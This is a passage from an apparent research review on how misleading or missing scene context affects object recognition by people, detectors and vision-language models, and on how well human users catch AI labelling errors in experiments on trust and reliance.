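People, CRTNet and CATNet all did worse with the wrong scene than with no scene. For people, part of this drop comes from pasting the object into a new scene, since their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from the original even when the new scene fitted. It is fairer to compare the two pasted conditions, where the wrong scene lowered accuracy by 26 points for people and 40 for CRTNet. Misleading scenes did less harm when the object was large and clear. For objects about eight degrees across, people's accuracy fell only from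 70.7 to 59.0 per cent.

DenseNet's scores hardly changed because it received almost none of the scene. People scored 21 points higher than DenseNet on the original photographs but 17 points lower when the scene was wrong. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the networks chose from 55 labels while people could type any word, so the change from column to column is more informative. It suggests that a system with less information can be more useful to a person when the scene is misleading.

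Bomatter and colleagues also avoided pasting by building 15,773 test images of household objects in a simulated home. They lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air, moved them to unlikely places, or made them two to four times larger than normal. They also combined the first two changes, so that an object floated in a room where it did not belong. For comparison, they included normal scenes and scenes where grey or visual noise replaced everything but the object. Each experiment had 400 participants, who again saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

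Each of these changes reduced human accuracy. Larger objects are normally easier to recognise, yet people did worse when an object was too large for its surroundings. When a small object both floated and was in an unlikely place, they did far worse than with no surroundings. These images have no pasted edges, so they are better evidence than the cut-and-paste photographs that a wrong scene can harm recognition more than a missing one. CRTNet's results were similar. On small objects, every violation made it less accurate than it was with no scene.

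### Detectors miss objects that do not fit

In all these experiments, a box marked the object's location for both people and models. In *Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations in a Synthetic 3D Environment*, a thesis on the simulated images, Karev (2021) distinguishes naming an object whose location is given from detection, in which the system must also find the object. The difference matters for reliance because a detector can overlook an object that a participant shown its location could not, and the analyst may then never look there.

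Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors, from the old Faster R-CNN to recent designs such as YOLO26M and RF-DETR. They took photographs with a single object and replaced the background with other natural scenes. To score how well an object and a scene fit, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If p(o) is the share of images that contain the object, p(s) the share that show the scene and p(o, s) the share with both, then:

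NPMI = ln[p(o, s) ÷ (p(o) × p(s))] ÷ −ln p(o, s)

Suppose boats appear in 10 per cent of images, harbours in 5 per cent, and both together in 4 per cent. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.5 per cent, so they occur together eight times as often as expected, and the NPMI is 0.65. A score of 0 means the pairing is no more common than chance, and a negative score means it is rarer. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated such percentages by running a separate detector over a large collection of scene photographs.

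With the new backgrounds, the detectors missed between 90 and 227 per cent more objects, depending on the detector. A detector that had missed 10 objects in every 100 would now miss between 19 and 33. False detections on the same images fell by between 33 and 61 per cent. This may be partly because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds in which they had found no detectable objects, whereas an ordinary street contains many more things that a detector could mistake for a car. When they kept the background and rotated the object instead, misses nearly doubled on average and false detections rose by about 6 per cent.

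Most of the new misses occurred because the detector proposed no box near the object, not because it gave the box a low score. A detector first proposes possible boxes, then discards those with low scores. In the least compatible scenes, the share of objects with any proposed box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5 per cent, but the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only about 3 per cent. Lowering the threshold for showing a box therefore recovered only some of the missing objects. An object without a box has no score, so a reviewer who uses the scores to decide where to look harder would have no cue to look for it. She would be making the omission error that Skitka's students made when their aid did not alert them.

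The detectors did best with objects and scenes that occur together about as often as chance would predict, and somewhat worse when the two were strongly associated. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow versions of familiar pairings, so a boat in a harbour no longer matches what they learned if the light or scale is different.

The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs sorted into five groups by NPMI. Compared with the middle group, misses were 29 to 66 per cent higher in the least compatible group and 8 to 23 per cent higher in the most compatible one. Editing is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, though objects may also differ between groups in size or visibility. Tests meant to find a detector's weak spots should include some very typical scenes as well as strange ones.

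Retraining can reduce the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained five versions of a YOLO detector with about 11,000 altered images added to the training set, using a different kind of alteration for each version. On ordinary photographs, the retrained detectors missed 9 to 21 per cent fewer objects than a detector trained without the altered images. Results from one version of a detector may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if the people using it have not changed. There are no human results for these images, so we do not know how many of the missed objects an analyst would have found.

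### Vision-language models also invent objects

Newer tests show that scene context can cause vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, to miss objects that are present and report objects that are absent. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, first asked four models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, a yes-or-no question about each of 50 photographs, such as whether a baseball field contained a bat. They then kept each photograph and its correct answer but asked about a different object, which was either present but unusual for the scene or absent but plausible there. The models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed and invented objects, fell from between 96 and 100 to around 60. Random guessing would give about 50.

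For their full test, Li and colleagues wrote 2,000 such questions and used them to evaluate 18 vision-language models and two detectors that search for any object named in words. The table gives the error rates of four of these 20 systems.

| System | Missed objects that were there | Reported objects that were not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 19% | 32% |
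| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8% | 45% |

GPT-5 mostly missed objects that were present, such as a prominent train in an office, while Grounding DINO mostly reported objects that were absent. The fall in false detections that Zlotnikov and colleagues found therefore does not hold for all detectors. They placed objects in scenes with little else to find, whereas Li and colleagues asked about objects that a viewer would expect in each scene. A reviewer would need to look for objects that GPT-5 had missed, but a reviewer using Grounding DINO would mostly need to reject objects that were not there.

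Two features of the test may exaggerate GPT-5's misses. First, Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the unusual objects. They gave it a list of the larger objects in a photograph, without the picture, and kept the smaller objects that it did not predict would be there. This makes the questions especially hard for a model that makes similar predictions to GPT-5's. Second, the chosen objects tend to be small. But size cannot fully explain the misses, because GPT-5 found only 84 per cent of the large objects in this test, compared with 94 per cent of those in an older test with ordinary questions.

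In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six smaller models to name the object at a marked place in a scene. They used inpainting to replace objects in ordinary scenes with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. Accuracy was about 80 per cent for the original objects, 50 per cent for new objects that fitted well and 40 per cent for those that fitted moderately or badly. About 30 points of the drop therefore came with replacing the object, even with one that fitted well, perhaps because the new objects were rarer or poorly inpainted. Only the other 10 points or so can be attributed to the object's fit with the scene.

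Merlo and colleagues' tests with visual noise are more relevant to the analyst's blurred shape. When they covered the surroundings with noise, the models got better at naming objects that did not belong. When they partly obscured the object instead, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent for original objects and almost to zero for the replacements. The models seem to have guessed from the scene, which often gave the right answer in an ordinary scene but almost never in an altered one. When a system labels a dark shape on a road "vehicle", the label may likewise reflect little more than the presence of the road, which the analyst already knows about.

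### When the person and the system make the same mistake

If a misleading scene causes only the person or only the system to mislabel an object, their labels differ, and the correct label can be used to fix the wrong one. If the scene leads both to the same wrong label, no disagreement alerts the person to the error.

How well an analyst and a system can do together depends on how far their errors overlap. In an invented example, each labels the same 100 misleading photographs and gets 60 right. If both are wrong on 35 of the photographs, the analyst is right on only 5 of the system's 40 errors. The pair could then get at most 65 right, even if she always knew which label to trust when they disagreed. If both are wrong on only 5, she is right on 35 of the system's errors, and the pair could get up to 95 right.

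One way to measure the overlap is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often the two are right or wrong together with how often this would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

If a person and a system each label 60 of 100 photographs correctly, the share on which they would be right or wrong together by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa compares their actual agreement with this share, and a value near zero means that their errors are unrelated. If they share 35 errors, they are right or wrong together on 90 photographs, and kappa is 0.79. If they share 5, they are right or wrong together on 30, and kappa is −0.46. Kappa does not show whether they chose the same wrong label, so with more than two labels a researcher also has to count identical errors.

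The published accuracies don't give the exact overlap, but they do set limits on it. In the wrong scenes in the earlier table, CRTNet was wrong on 58.8 per cent of the two-degree objects and people were right on 22.3 per cent. People would have been right on at most 38 per cent of CRTNet's errors (22.3 ÷ 58.8), and possibly on none. In the original scenes, CRTNet was wrong on 21.6 per cent and people were right on 66.8 per cent, so they could have been right on all of its errors. People had much less chance of catching the system's mistakes at a glance in the scenes where it made most of them.

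Bomatter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the accuracy of people and CRTNet in the simulated home, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet. They calculated it from average scores in 12 conditions. It shows that people and CRTNet were less accurate on the same kinds of scene, but they could still have failed on different images within each kind. Averages can hide much of this variation. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found that adding irrelevant pictures to sentences changed about a fifth of the labels that 13 vision-language models gave them, yet the models' overall agreement with human labels stayed almost the same.

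A second system may not be a good check either. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three widely used networks all labelled an out-of-place, non-food object "mashed potato", with scores between 55 and 68 per cent. An analyst who saw three systems agree would have good reason to believe them, unless she knew that the same kind of scene could mislead them all.

The overlap probably depends on how long people can look. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, writes that moving an object to an unusual background generally does not impair human recognition, although it does affect image classifiers. The experiments above seem to contradict this, perhaps because their participants saw most images for only a fifth of a second, and Mueller notes that context helps people especially when time is short. Someone who can study a photograph for a minute may recognise a car in a kitchen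 without trouble. If so, only the system would make most of the errors caused by a strange scene, and the person could correct them. A guard watching several screens is closer to the participants who had only a glance. Extra time would help less when a shape is too small or blurred to identify from its own features, because the scene may then be the only evidence available to either the person or the system.

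Mueller's main argument is that people expect a classifier to recognise things the way they do. An analyst who makes this assumption will be least suspicious of the system on images she finds easy. If she immediately sees a boat in a car park, she may assume the detector would mark one too, and never search the other car parks for boats it has missed.

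## Experiments that change the image or context the user sees

To learn whether the analyst would accept a wrong label because the scene supports it, a researcher has to show people altered scenes together with a system's outputs. No published experiment seems to do this in full. Such an experiment would cross two factors, showing both correct and wrong outputs with each of three kinds of scene: normal scenes, scenes with the context removed and scenes with misleading context.

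Misleading scenes cause detector errors, so an experiment needs to vary scene type and output correctness independently. If a researcher only ran a detector on misleading scenes and recorded which outputs people accepted, most of the outputs might be wrong. Someone who rejected nearly everything because the pictures looked odd would then score as well as someone who recognised the errors. Including correct outputs in misleading scenes would distinguish the two, since only the first person would reject those as well.

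Suitable images for these experiments already exist. Zhang and colleagues showed people altered scenes without a system's labels. Zlotnikov and colleagues, who tested only detectors, removed the context from some images by replacing the background with a solid colour, a gradient or soft visual noise.

Other researchers have shown people a system's outputs while varying how clear the whole image is, which pictures appear beside it, or what people know about the task. These experiments give partial evidence about how changing the scene would affect people's reliance on the system.

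### Cropped and blurred images

In the closest experiment, *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues asked 74 people, mostly students, to judge labels from AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The researchers chose 160 photographs of animals, vehicles, food and other everyday subjects so that AlexNet labelled half of them correctly. They left half of the photographs clear and cropped and blurred the rest, so that participants could see only part of the contents. Each participant judged 40 photographs in each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect label and clear or obscured photograph.

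Participants first rated how familiar the contents of the photograph were. They then saw the label and rated their trust in the classifier. Finally, they could type over the label, and Ingram and colleagues counted every label left unchanged as accepted. The table shows the averages, with trust and familiarity on scales from 0 to 100.

| Label and photograph | Labels accepted | Trust | Familiarity |
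|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, clear photograph | 86.9% | 72.1 | 92.9 |
| Right label, unclear photograph | 60.2% | 51.3 | 41.3 |
| Wrong label, unclear photograph | 31.3% | 36.1 | 29.9 |
| Wrong label, clear photograph | 6.6% | 23.6 | 92.3 |

Cropping and blurring increased both kinds of error. On clear photographs, participants accepted 6.6 per cent of the wrong labels and rejected 13.1 per cent of the right ones. On unclear photographs, the figures were 31.3 and 39.8 per cent. The two increases almost cancelled out, so the share of all labels that participants accepted fell only from 46.8 to 45.8 per cent. A researcher who recorded only agreement with the system would have missed the effect of image quality.

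Signal detection theory separates the two effects. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 2.63 on clear photographs and 0.75 on unclear ones, while c barely changes, from 0.19 to 0.11. Participants were much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones when the photographs were unclear, but about as ready to accept a label. These figures cover all the labels, including those that participants would have chosen themselves. The comparable d′ for the invented road analyst is 0.69, so participants did about as well as she did on unclear photographs.

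The averages also leave out large differences between people. On unclear photographs, participants accepted an average of 31% of wrong labels, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so some accepted very few of these labels while others accepted more than half. Each person's rate is based on about 40 photographs, so it is far more reliable than a score based on two questions.

Trust followed a similar pattern to acceptance. The gap in trust between right and wrong labels was 48 points on clear photographs and 15 on unclear ones. Ingram and colleagues had asked participants to rate their trust over the whole experiment so far, but such ratings should not change that much from one photograph to the next. Participants were probably also rating the label in front of them. The slider reset to 50 before each photograph, which may have drawn uncertain participants towards the middle.

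Even so, trust and acceptance did not always match. When AlexNet labelled a rowboat "speedboat", most participants rejected the label but still reported fairly high trust, perhaps because the mistake was reasonable. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust machines accepted slightly more of the right labels, but no more of the wrong ones.

The main difficulty for studying scene context is that cropping and blurring hid parts of the object as well as its surroundings, so the fall in d′ does not measure how much people lost by not seeing the scene. Ingram and colleagues blurred only the pictures that people saw, so AlexNet had a sharper picture than the person, but they do not specify whether it classified the cropped version or the whole photograph. The road analyst is in the opposite position when she can use surroundings that a detector leaves out.

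Among the unclear photographs, participants rated those that AlexNet got wrong as less familiar (30 on average) than those it got right (41). Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain part of the difference in trust and acceptance. Participants who doubted a label but had no better one could type "No" or "Don't know", so the experiment measured trust, acceptance and the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, but not the accuracy of the final labels.

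### Confidence displays and heatmaps

The same participants used four versions of the screen. One showed only the label. The others added AlexNet's confidence as a colour (red, yellow or green), as a percentage, or as a bar graph of the five most probable labels. Ingram and colleagues hoped this information would be especially useful for the unclear photographs.

Showing confidence information made little difference to trust or acceptance. Average trust was between 44.7 and 47.5 for all four versions, and average acceptance was between 45.3 and 47.3 per cent. No display measurably changed how much people's acceptance depended on whether the label was right, even on unclear photographs. Yet 93 per cent of the participants preferred a version with confidence information. Half of them chose the bar graph, which also took the longest to use, at 19.2 seconds per photograph compared with 16.4 for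 the label alone.

This may be because AlexNet was wrong so often that its confidence hardly mattered to people. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, tested this idea with a more accurate system and a different display. He showed 49 people 240 new photographs, none of them cropped or blurred, with labels from SqueezeNet, a 2016 classifier. SqueezeNet was right on 90 per cent of the photographs in half of the blocks and on 60 per cent in the others.

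The new display was a heatmap, which colours the areas of a photograph that most influenced the classifier's label. Participants used four versions of the screen: the label alone, the label with confidence, the label with a heatmap, and the label with both. A heatmap could help when the scene is misleading. For example, if the colours covered the road but not the dark shape, the analyst might suspect that the classifier chose the label "vehicle" because of the road.

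Trust again did not change significantly, with averages between 63.5 and 65.4. Participants also rated how well they understood why the classifier had chosen each label. These ratings rose from 68.7 with the label alone to 71.8 with the heatmap and 71.9 with both displays, but only the increase with the heatmap alone was statistically significant. The heatmap raised ratings by 5 to 9 points for wrong labels and by 2 to 3 points for right ones.

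Ingram told participants to rate whether a decision made sense regardless of whether it was right, so a higher rating for an error does not show that they recognised it as an error. He also repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that people who see which area a network responded to still do not know what the network did with it. For example, a heatmap centred on the boulder would not show the analyst why the system classified it as a vehicle.

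The acceptance figures do not show how well participants told right labels from wrong ones, because Ingram reports acceptance for each display without separating the two. Participants accepted between 72.5 and 73.3 per cent of labels with each version, and 75 per cent of the labels were right. A participant could reach 73 per cent by accepting 95 per cent of the right labels and 7 per cent of the wrong ones, or by accepting 80 per cent of the right ones and 52 per cent of the wrong ones. Ingram also counted a label as accepted when the participant pressed a button marked "Unsure".

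The sample was small because the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the work. Ingram estimates that he would have needed about 108 people for full statistical power, so a modest effect on trust could have gone unnoticed. People's preferences were again a poor guide to what helped them. Of the 49 people, 22 preferred the version with everything and only four preferred the heatmap alone, the only display that significantly improved their understanding.

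### Noise that affects both the person and the system

Ingram's displays changed what people knew about the classifier, and the blur made the photographs harder only for people. But fog gives both the analyst and the detector a worse picture. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers came closer to this situation by degrading photographs for both people and the classifier.

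The researchers applied eight levels of phase noise, from none to very strong, to 256 photographs in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Any photograph can be described as a sum of many wave-like patterns of light and dark. Phase noise shifts these patterns by random amounts, which breaks up edges and shapes in both the object and the background.

The researchers then trained three versions of VGG-19, a classifier from 2014, to be less accurate than people, about as accurate, and more accurate. Each of 132 online participants worked with one version and saw its predictions for 192 of the photographs but not for the other 64. The predictions appeared beside the photograph as a grid of the 16 categories, with darker green meaning a higher probability. Participants chose a category, stated their confidence and then learned the correct answer.

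This was a concurrent test, so the researchers had to compare answers from different people. They showed everyone the same photographs in different orders, so that some people saw each photograph with help and others saw it without.

People were more accurate with help from any of the three classifiers. Those who worked with the weakest one did better than both the classifier alone and unaided people, a result called complementarity. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also estimated how well each pair of person and classifier could have done by counting a photograph as correct whenever either the unaided person or the classifier got it right. The participants came close to this figure with all three classifiers.

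This result is impressive because the estimate assumes that someone always knows whether to believe the participant or the classifier. The estimate is not a strict upper limit, however, because the grid also displayed the classifier's second and third choices. A participant could have recognised the right category among them even when the participant and the classifier would each have been wrong alone.

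Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants showed no automation bias, which they define as always taking the classifier's answer. Doing so would have made the participants exactly as accurate as the classifier. This standard is much more extreme than accepting too many wrong outputs. If a task has two labels and the system is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who accepts 98 per cent of its correct labels and 80 per cent of its wrong ones will be right 82.4 per cent of the time. That person is more accurate than the system but still accepts most of its errors. The researchers measured accuracy with and without help, but they did not report how often people accepted wrong outputs, and they did not measure trust.

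The researchers point out that the conditions also favoured good decisions. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, and stating their confidence may have made them think harder. Participants had to pass a test by naming the objects in four out of five noisy photographs without help. They also learned when to believe the classifier because they saw the correct answer after every photograph, whereas an analyst who labels road photographs rarely finds out which of her answers were wrong.

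Another reason not to apply the result directly to misleading scenes is that noise removes evidence without favouring a particular wrong answer. A person and a classifier that both struggle with a noisy picture of a bear may therefore guess differently, whereas a misleading scene can push both towards the same mistake. Even with noise, the classifiers tended to do badly on the photographs that people felt unsure about, but the unsure participants still did far better than they would have by copying the classifier.

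### Pictures and cues added to the scene

Researchers can also leave the photograph unchanged and place something next to it. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) did this to help people predict a classifier's mistakes, and found that it also made people worse at recognising what the photographs showed.

The classifier first turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, called features, which describe its visual properties. A second stage used the features to decide whether the photograph had to do with baseball. Glasgow and colleagues reduced the lists to positions on a flat map, where photographs with similar features lie close together. A photograph's nearest neighbours on the map are the ones the classifier treats as most like it, but they may show a different sport.

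The 149 participants each judged 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For every photograph, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer and then saw its actual answer. One group saw only the photographs throughout. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours in a row underneath.

The group without neighbours labelled 98.1 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the group with neighbours 94.9 per cent. The second figure understates the effect because it includes the first block, before the neighbours appeared, when the group got 98.9 per cent right. Its accuracy then fell to 92.4 per cent in the second block and 93.4 per cent in the third, about six times as many errors as in the first block. On two of the photographs, 73 and 56 per cent of the group with neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99 per cent of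 the group without.

Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the participants had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did. They call this "mechanomorphizing", the reverse of people's habit, described by Mueller, of assuming that a classifier sees as they do. The row of pictures as a whole may also have influenced participants' answers. In either case, the display weakened the independent judgement people need to notice a wrong label.

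The neighbours improved people's predictions of the classifier. In the last block, the group with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, and the other group predicted 12.8. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a participant who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. Even after practice and feedback, the group with neighbours barely did better than that. The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the category the classifier had chosen, and made predictions worse when few did.

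The effect on people's own labelling may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category. The experiment also did not measure trust or acceptance, because participants labelled each photograph before they learned the classifier's answer and could not change their labels afterwards. The neighbours affected only the person, since the classifier had already made its decisions, and they were separate photographs rather than scene context. Still, the result shows that adults can misjudge a sharp, ordinary photograph, with no time limit, because of what surrounds it on the screen.

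Cues drawn onto a scene can also influence where people look. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 people to find a target among 48 objects in a three-dimensional room. Some searched unaided, and others had cues from an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view. The researchers examined how people coped when a cue was wrong. The title suggests that such cues can be fast and accurate but sometimes too compelling. The experiment compared kinds of cue, so it doesn't show whether people find a wrong cue harder to resist when it points to an object that suits its surroundings.

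### Information about the task is not scene context

Several experiments give people "contextual information", a term their designers use for something other than scene context. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term for anything beyond the system's prediction that helps people make better decisions. This could be a weather report, a table of past results or the system's accuracy on similar cases.

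A researcher can give or withhold information about the task without changing the picture, and the analyst can read it and decide what it implies. Scene context is part of the image, so it can affect how both she and the system recognise the object in the first place. If she reads in a bulletin that a road is foggy, she has information about the task, whereas fog in the photograph is scene context and may hide the vehicle from both her and the detector.

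In the first of these experiments, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people to play the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars, a task that did not involve recognising images (*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, 2022). In each of ten trials, a participant looked at charts of a planned landing and decided whether to go ahead. A computer then gave its recommendation, and the participant made a final decision.

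The researchers formed six groups by combining three levels of information about conditions on Mars with two ways of using the charts. Some participants received no information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, some saw this information, and some saw it and answered questions about it. At each level, some participants only looked at the charts, while others also had to rate each chart as good, bad or uncertain.

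Before people saw the computer's recommendation, their answers matched it on 60 to 85 per cent of trials if they didn't have the information, and on 80 to 95 per cent if they did. The computer was always right, so the information had improved their own judgement. After seeing the recommendation, all the groups agreed with it on about 90 per cent of trials. People without the information changed their minds more often, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as over-reliance.

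If over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, people could not over-rely on the computer in this experiment, because it made no mistakes. Every switch to its answer replaced a wrong decision with a right one. People without the information had more mistakes to correct and corrected many of them, which is a reason to call their reliance appropriate. The experiment measured trust by questionnaire and also recorded agreement, but it could not show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

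In a later experiment, Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, analysed data from 180 people who performed the same task with a computer adviser. The adviser was right on 60 per cent of trials and failed in particular weather conditions. Participants received the information about conditions, a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, both, or neither.

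Srivastava and Feigh found that about 70 per cent of final decisions were right when people had neither an explanation nor knowledge of the conditions, and about 80 per cent when they had either or both. When the computer was right, people who had this help moved closer to accepting every recommendation. When it was wrong, their agreement fell towards 40 per cent, which still meant following a large share of the bad advice. People with only an explanation deferred to the computer slightly more often than people who knew the conditions.

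The information helped in the same way as the fog in the earlier invented example, because one of the screens showed the weather in which the computer failed. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited charts that contradicted its advice or were ambiguous, which an attentive reader could notice. That may be why the explanations helped, but it would not apply to many recognition systems. For example, an explanation for a boulder labelled "vehicle" might mention the road and the tyre marks, and sound reasonable.

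Srivastava and Feigh took the data for two of the four conditions from earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, which is too few to judge individuals. Still, the researchers recorded how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so the experiment provides some evidence about how well people told right advice from wrong, as well as about trust. The information and explanations affected only the person, because the researchers had fixed the computer's answers in advance.

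Spitzer and colleagues studied delegation instead. Their 240 participants looked at records of people's education, occupation and working hours, and had to determine whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. For every record, they could make the prediction themselves or hand it over to a system without first seeing its answer. The experiment measured delegation and joint performance, and the extra information again affected only the participants.

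One group received no extra information. A second could see how incomes varied with each attribute, such as the share of people with a doctorate who earned more than the threshold. A third could see how accurate the system was for each attribute, and a fourth could see both. Only the fourth group did significantly better with the system than the first group. Knowing about incomes made people delegate less, and knowing about the system's accuracy made them delegate more.

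We should expect this if a good decision depends on comparing the detector's ability with the analyst's own. An analyst who is warned that the detector often misses boats in car parks still needs to know how well she can find such boats herself. However, the experiment used tables rather than photographs, so it cannot show whether people could use such a warning while looking at a misleading scene.

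### Why a misleading scene may work differently

The table compares the experiments by what they changed and what they measured. The column on right and wrong outputs matters most, because a researcher needs separate results for each to calculate how well people tell them apart.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Who was affected | What they measured | Right and wrong outputs scored separately? |
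|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingram and colleagues | Cropped and blurred the image | Person, possibly also the system | Trust and acceptance | Yes |
| Ingram | Added confidence and heatmaps | Person | Trust, understanding and acceptance | Not for acceptance |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Added noise to the image | Both | Accuracy with and without help | No |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Added similar images | Person | Own labelling and predictions of the system | No output to accept |
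| Srivastava and colleagues | Gave task information | Person | Trust and agreement | No wrong outputs |
| Srivastava and Feigh | Gave task information and explanations | Person | Trust and agreement | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Gave task information | Person | Delegation and joint performance | No output to accept |

Two of the experiments scored right and wrong outputs separately, but one degraded the object along with the scene, and the other did not ask people to recognise anything. It may be reasonable to use the results for blurred photographs to predict the effect of removing context. People who can see only a small patch of the picture have less evidence, so we expect d′ to fall. Predictions about misleading context are much less certain.

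Users can see when a photograph is blurred or noisy. Ingram and colleagues' participants noticed, as their familiarity ratings fell from about 92 to between 30 and 41, and their trust ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. But a photograph with a misleading background can be sharp. If the analyst sees a boulder on a road and takes it for a car, she has no visible reason to be careful. She may accept the wrong label as readily as Ingram's participants accepted right labels on clear photographs.

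An analyst might instead find a car in a kitchen so strange that she distrusts whatever the system says about the picture, including the correct label "car". Her over-reliance would then fall, but her under-reliance would rise. She would need a reason to believe the system, whereas an analyst who over-relies on it needs a reason to doubt it. Which reaction is more common probably depends on how obvious the mismatch is and how long people have to look. Researchers could find out only by including enough misleading scenes that the system labels correctly.

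## Experiments that change how often and how the system errs

A researcher who needs a set number of correct and wrong outputs can decide in advance what the system will show. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used made-up outputs to study whether people catch fewer errors as a system becomes more accurate. This matters because improving a detector may also give its users less reason to check it.

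### More accurate systems and the errors people catch

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments with a standard search puzzle. Each picture contained ten grey shapes on a cloudy background. Participants had to say whether any of the shapes was a perfect T, with a centred crossbar. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars. Of the 120 pictures, 72 contained a perfect T. Participants could look for as long as they liked and never learned whether their answers were right.

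In the first experiment, 37 people did the puzzle without help and answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly. In the second, 208 people (210 according to slides from an earlier talk, Matzen's *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (2022)) also saw a blue box around the shape that a machine-learning system had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers divided them into six groups and told everyone that the system could be wrong. Depending on the group, the boxes were correct on between 50 and 95 per cent of the pictures.

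The system made three kinds of error equally often: it left a T unmarked, marked a wrong shape in a picture without a T, or marked a wrong shape when there was a T elsewhere in the picture. Someone who accepted the box in the last case would answer "yes" and be right by accident, so a person who followed every output would be right more often than the system's stated accuracy. The middle row of the table shows how many right answers that person would give, calculated from the number of errors of each kind.

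| Outputs that were correct | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from following every output | 67% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Right answers that participants gave | 87% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

Even a system that was wrong half the time helped, because checking the shape inside a box is much quicker than searching the whole picture. With the less accurate systems, participants achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than both unaided people and the system alone. Their advantage over the system shrank from 20 percentage points to almost nothing as its accuracy rose to 95 per cent, at which point they could have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

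Participants also caught a smaller share of the errors when the system was more accurate. When its accuracy was 90 per cent rather than 70 per cent, they rejected 89 rather than 94 per cent of the false boxes in pictures without a T, and found 52 rather than 66 per cent of the unmarked Ts. Unaided people had found about 74 per cent of all the Ts, so the absence of a box seems to have made people worse at finding a T.

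However, participants left fewer errors uncorrected with the more accurate system. The system with 70 per cent accuracy left 12 Ts unmarked, and participants overlooked 34 per cent of them, or about four. The system with 90 per cent accuracy left only four unmarked, and participants overlooked about two. Even if they had stopped looking for unmarked Ts altogether, they would have overlooked only those four, about as many as with the weaker system. The decline in error catching therefore doesn't justify choosing a less accurate system, although it is a reason not to count on users as a safeguard.

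### How consistent the decline is

The later experiments give weaker support for the decline. Participants in the second experiment held a "master" qualification, which Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gives to workers with a good record. There were too few of them for the larger experiments that followed, so Matzen and colleagues recruited ordinary workers, who caught fewer errors. The table shows the share of errors that participants corrected in four of the experiments.

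| Experiment | Error | System 70% correct | System 80% correct | System 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: mixed errors, "master" workers | False box | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| | Unmarked T | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| 3: only one kind of error per group | False box | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| | Unmarked T | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 4: asked to classify every picture correctly | False box | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| | Unmarked T | 28% | 20% | 30% |
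| 5: warned to look out for errors in general | False box | 49% | 64% | 63% |
| | Unmarked T | 35% | 35% | 41% |

In experiment 3, the figures fell as the system improved, but the trend was not statistically significant. In experiments 4 and 5, people caught more false boxes with the 90 per cent system than with one of the less accurate systems. The safer conclusion is therefore that high accuracy can make people less careful, not that it always does. The estimates are also rough, because each participant saw only four errors of each kind in the mixed lists at 90 per cent accuracy, and two at 95 per cent.

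Unmarked Ts were harder to catch than false boxes in every row. Participants could reject a false box just by looking inside it, but they had to search the picture to find an unmarked T. The response times suggest that participants made the two mistakes for different reasons. In experiment 3, people who accepted false boxes answered faster than those who rejected them, so they probably hadn't checked inside the boxes. People who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it. Many had apparently searched and failed, so better calibrated trust would not have helped them much.

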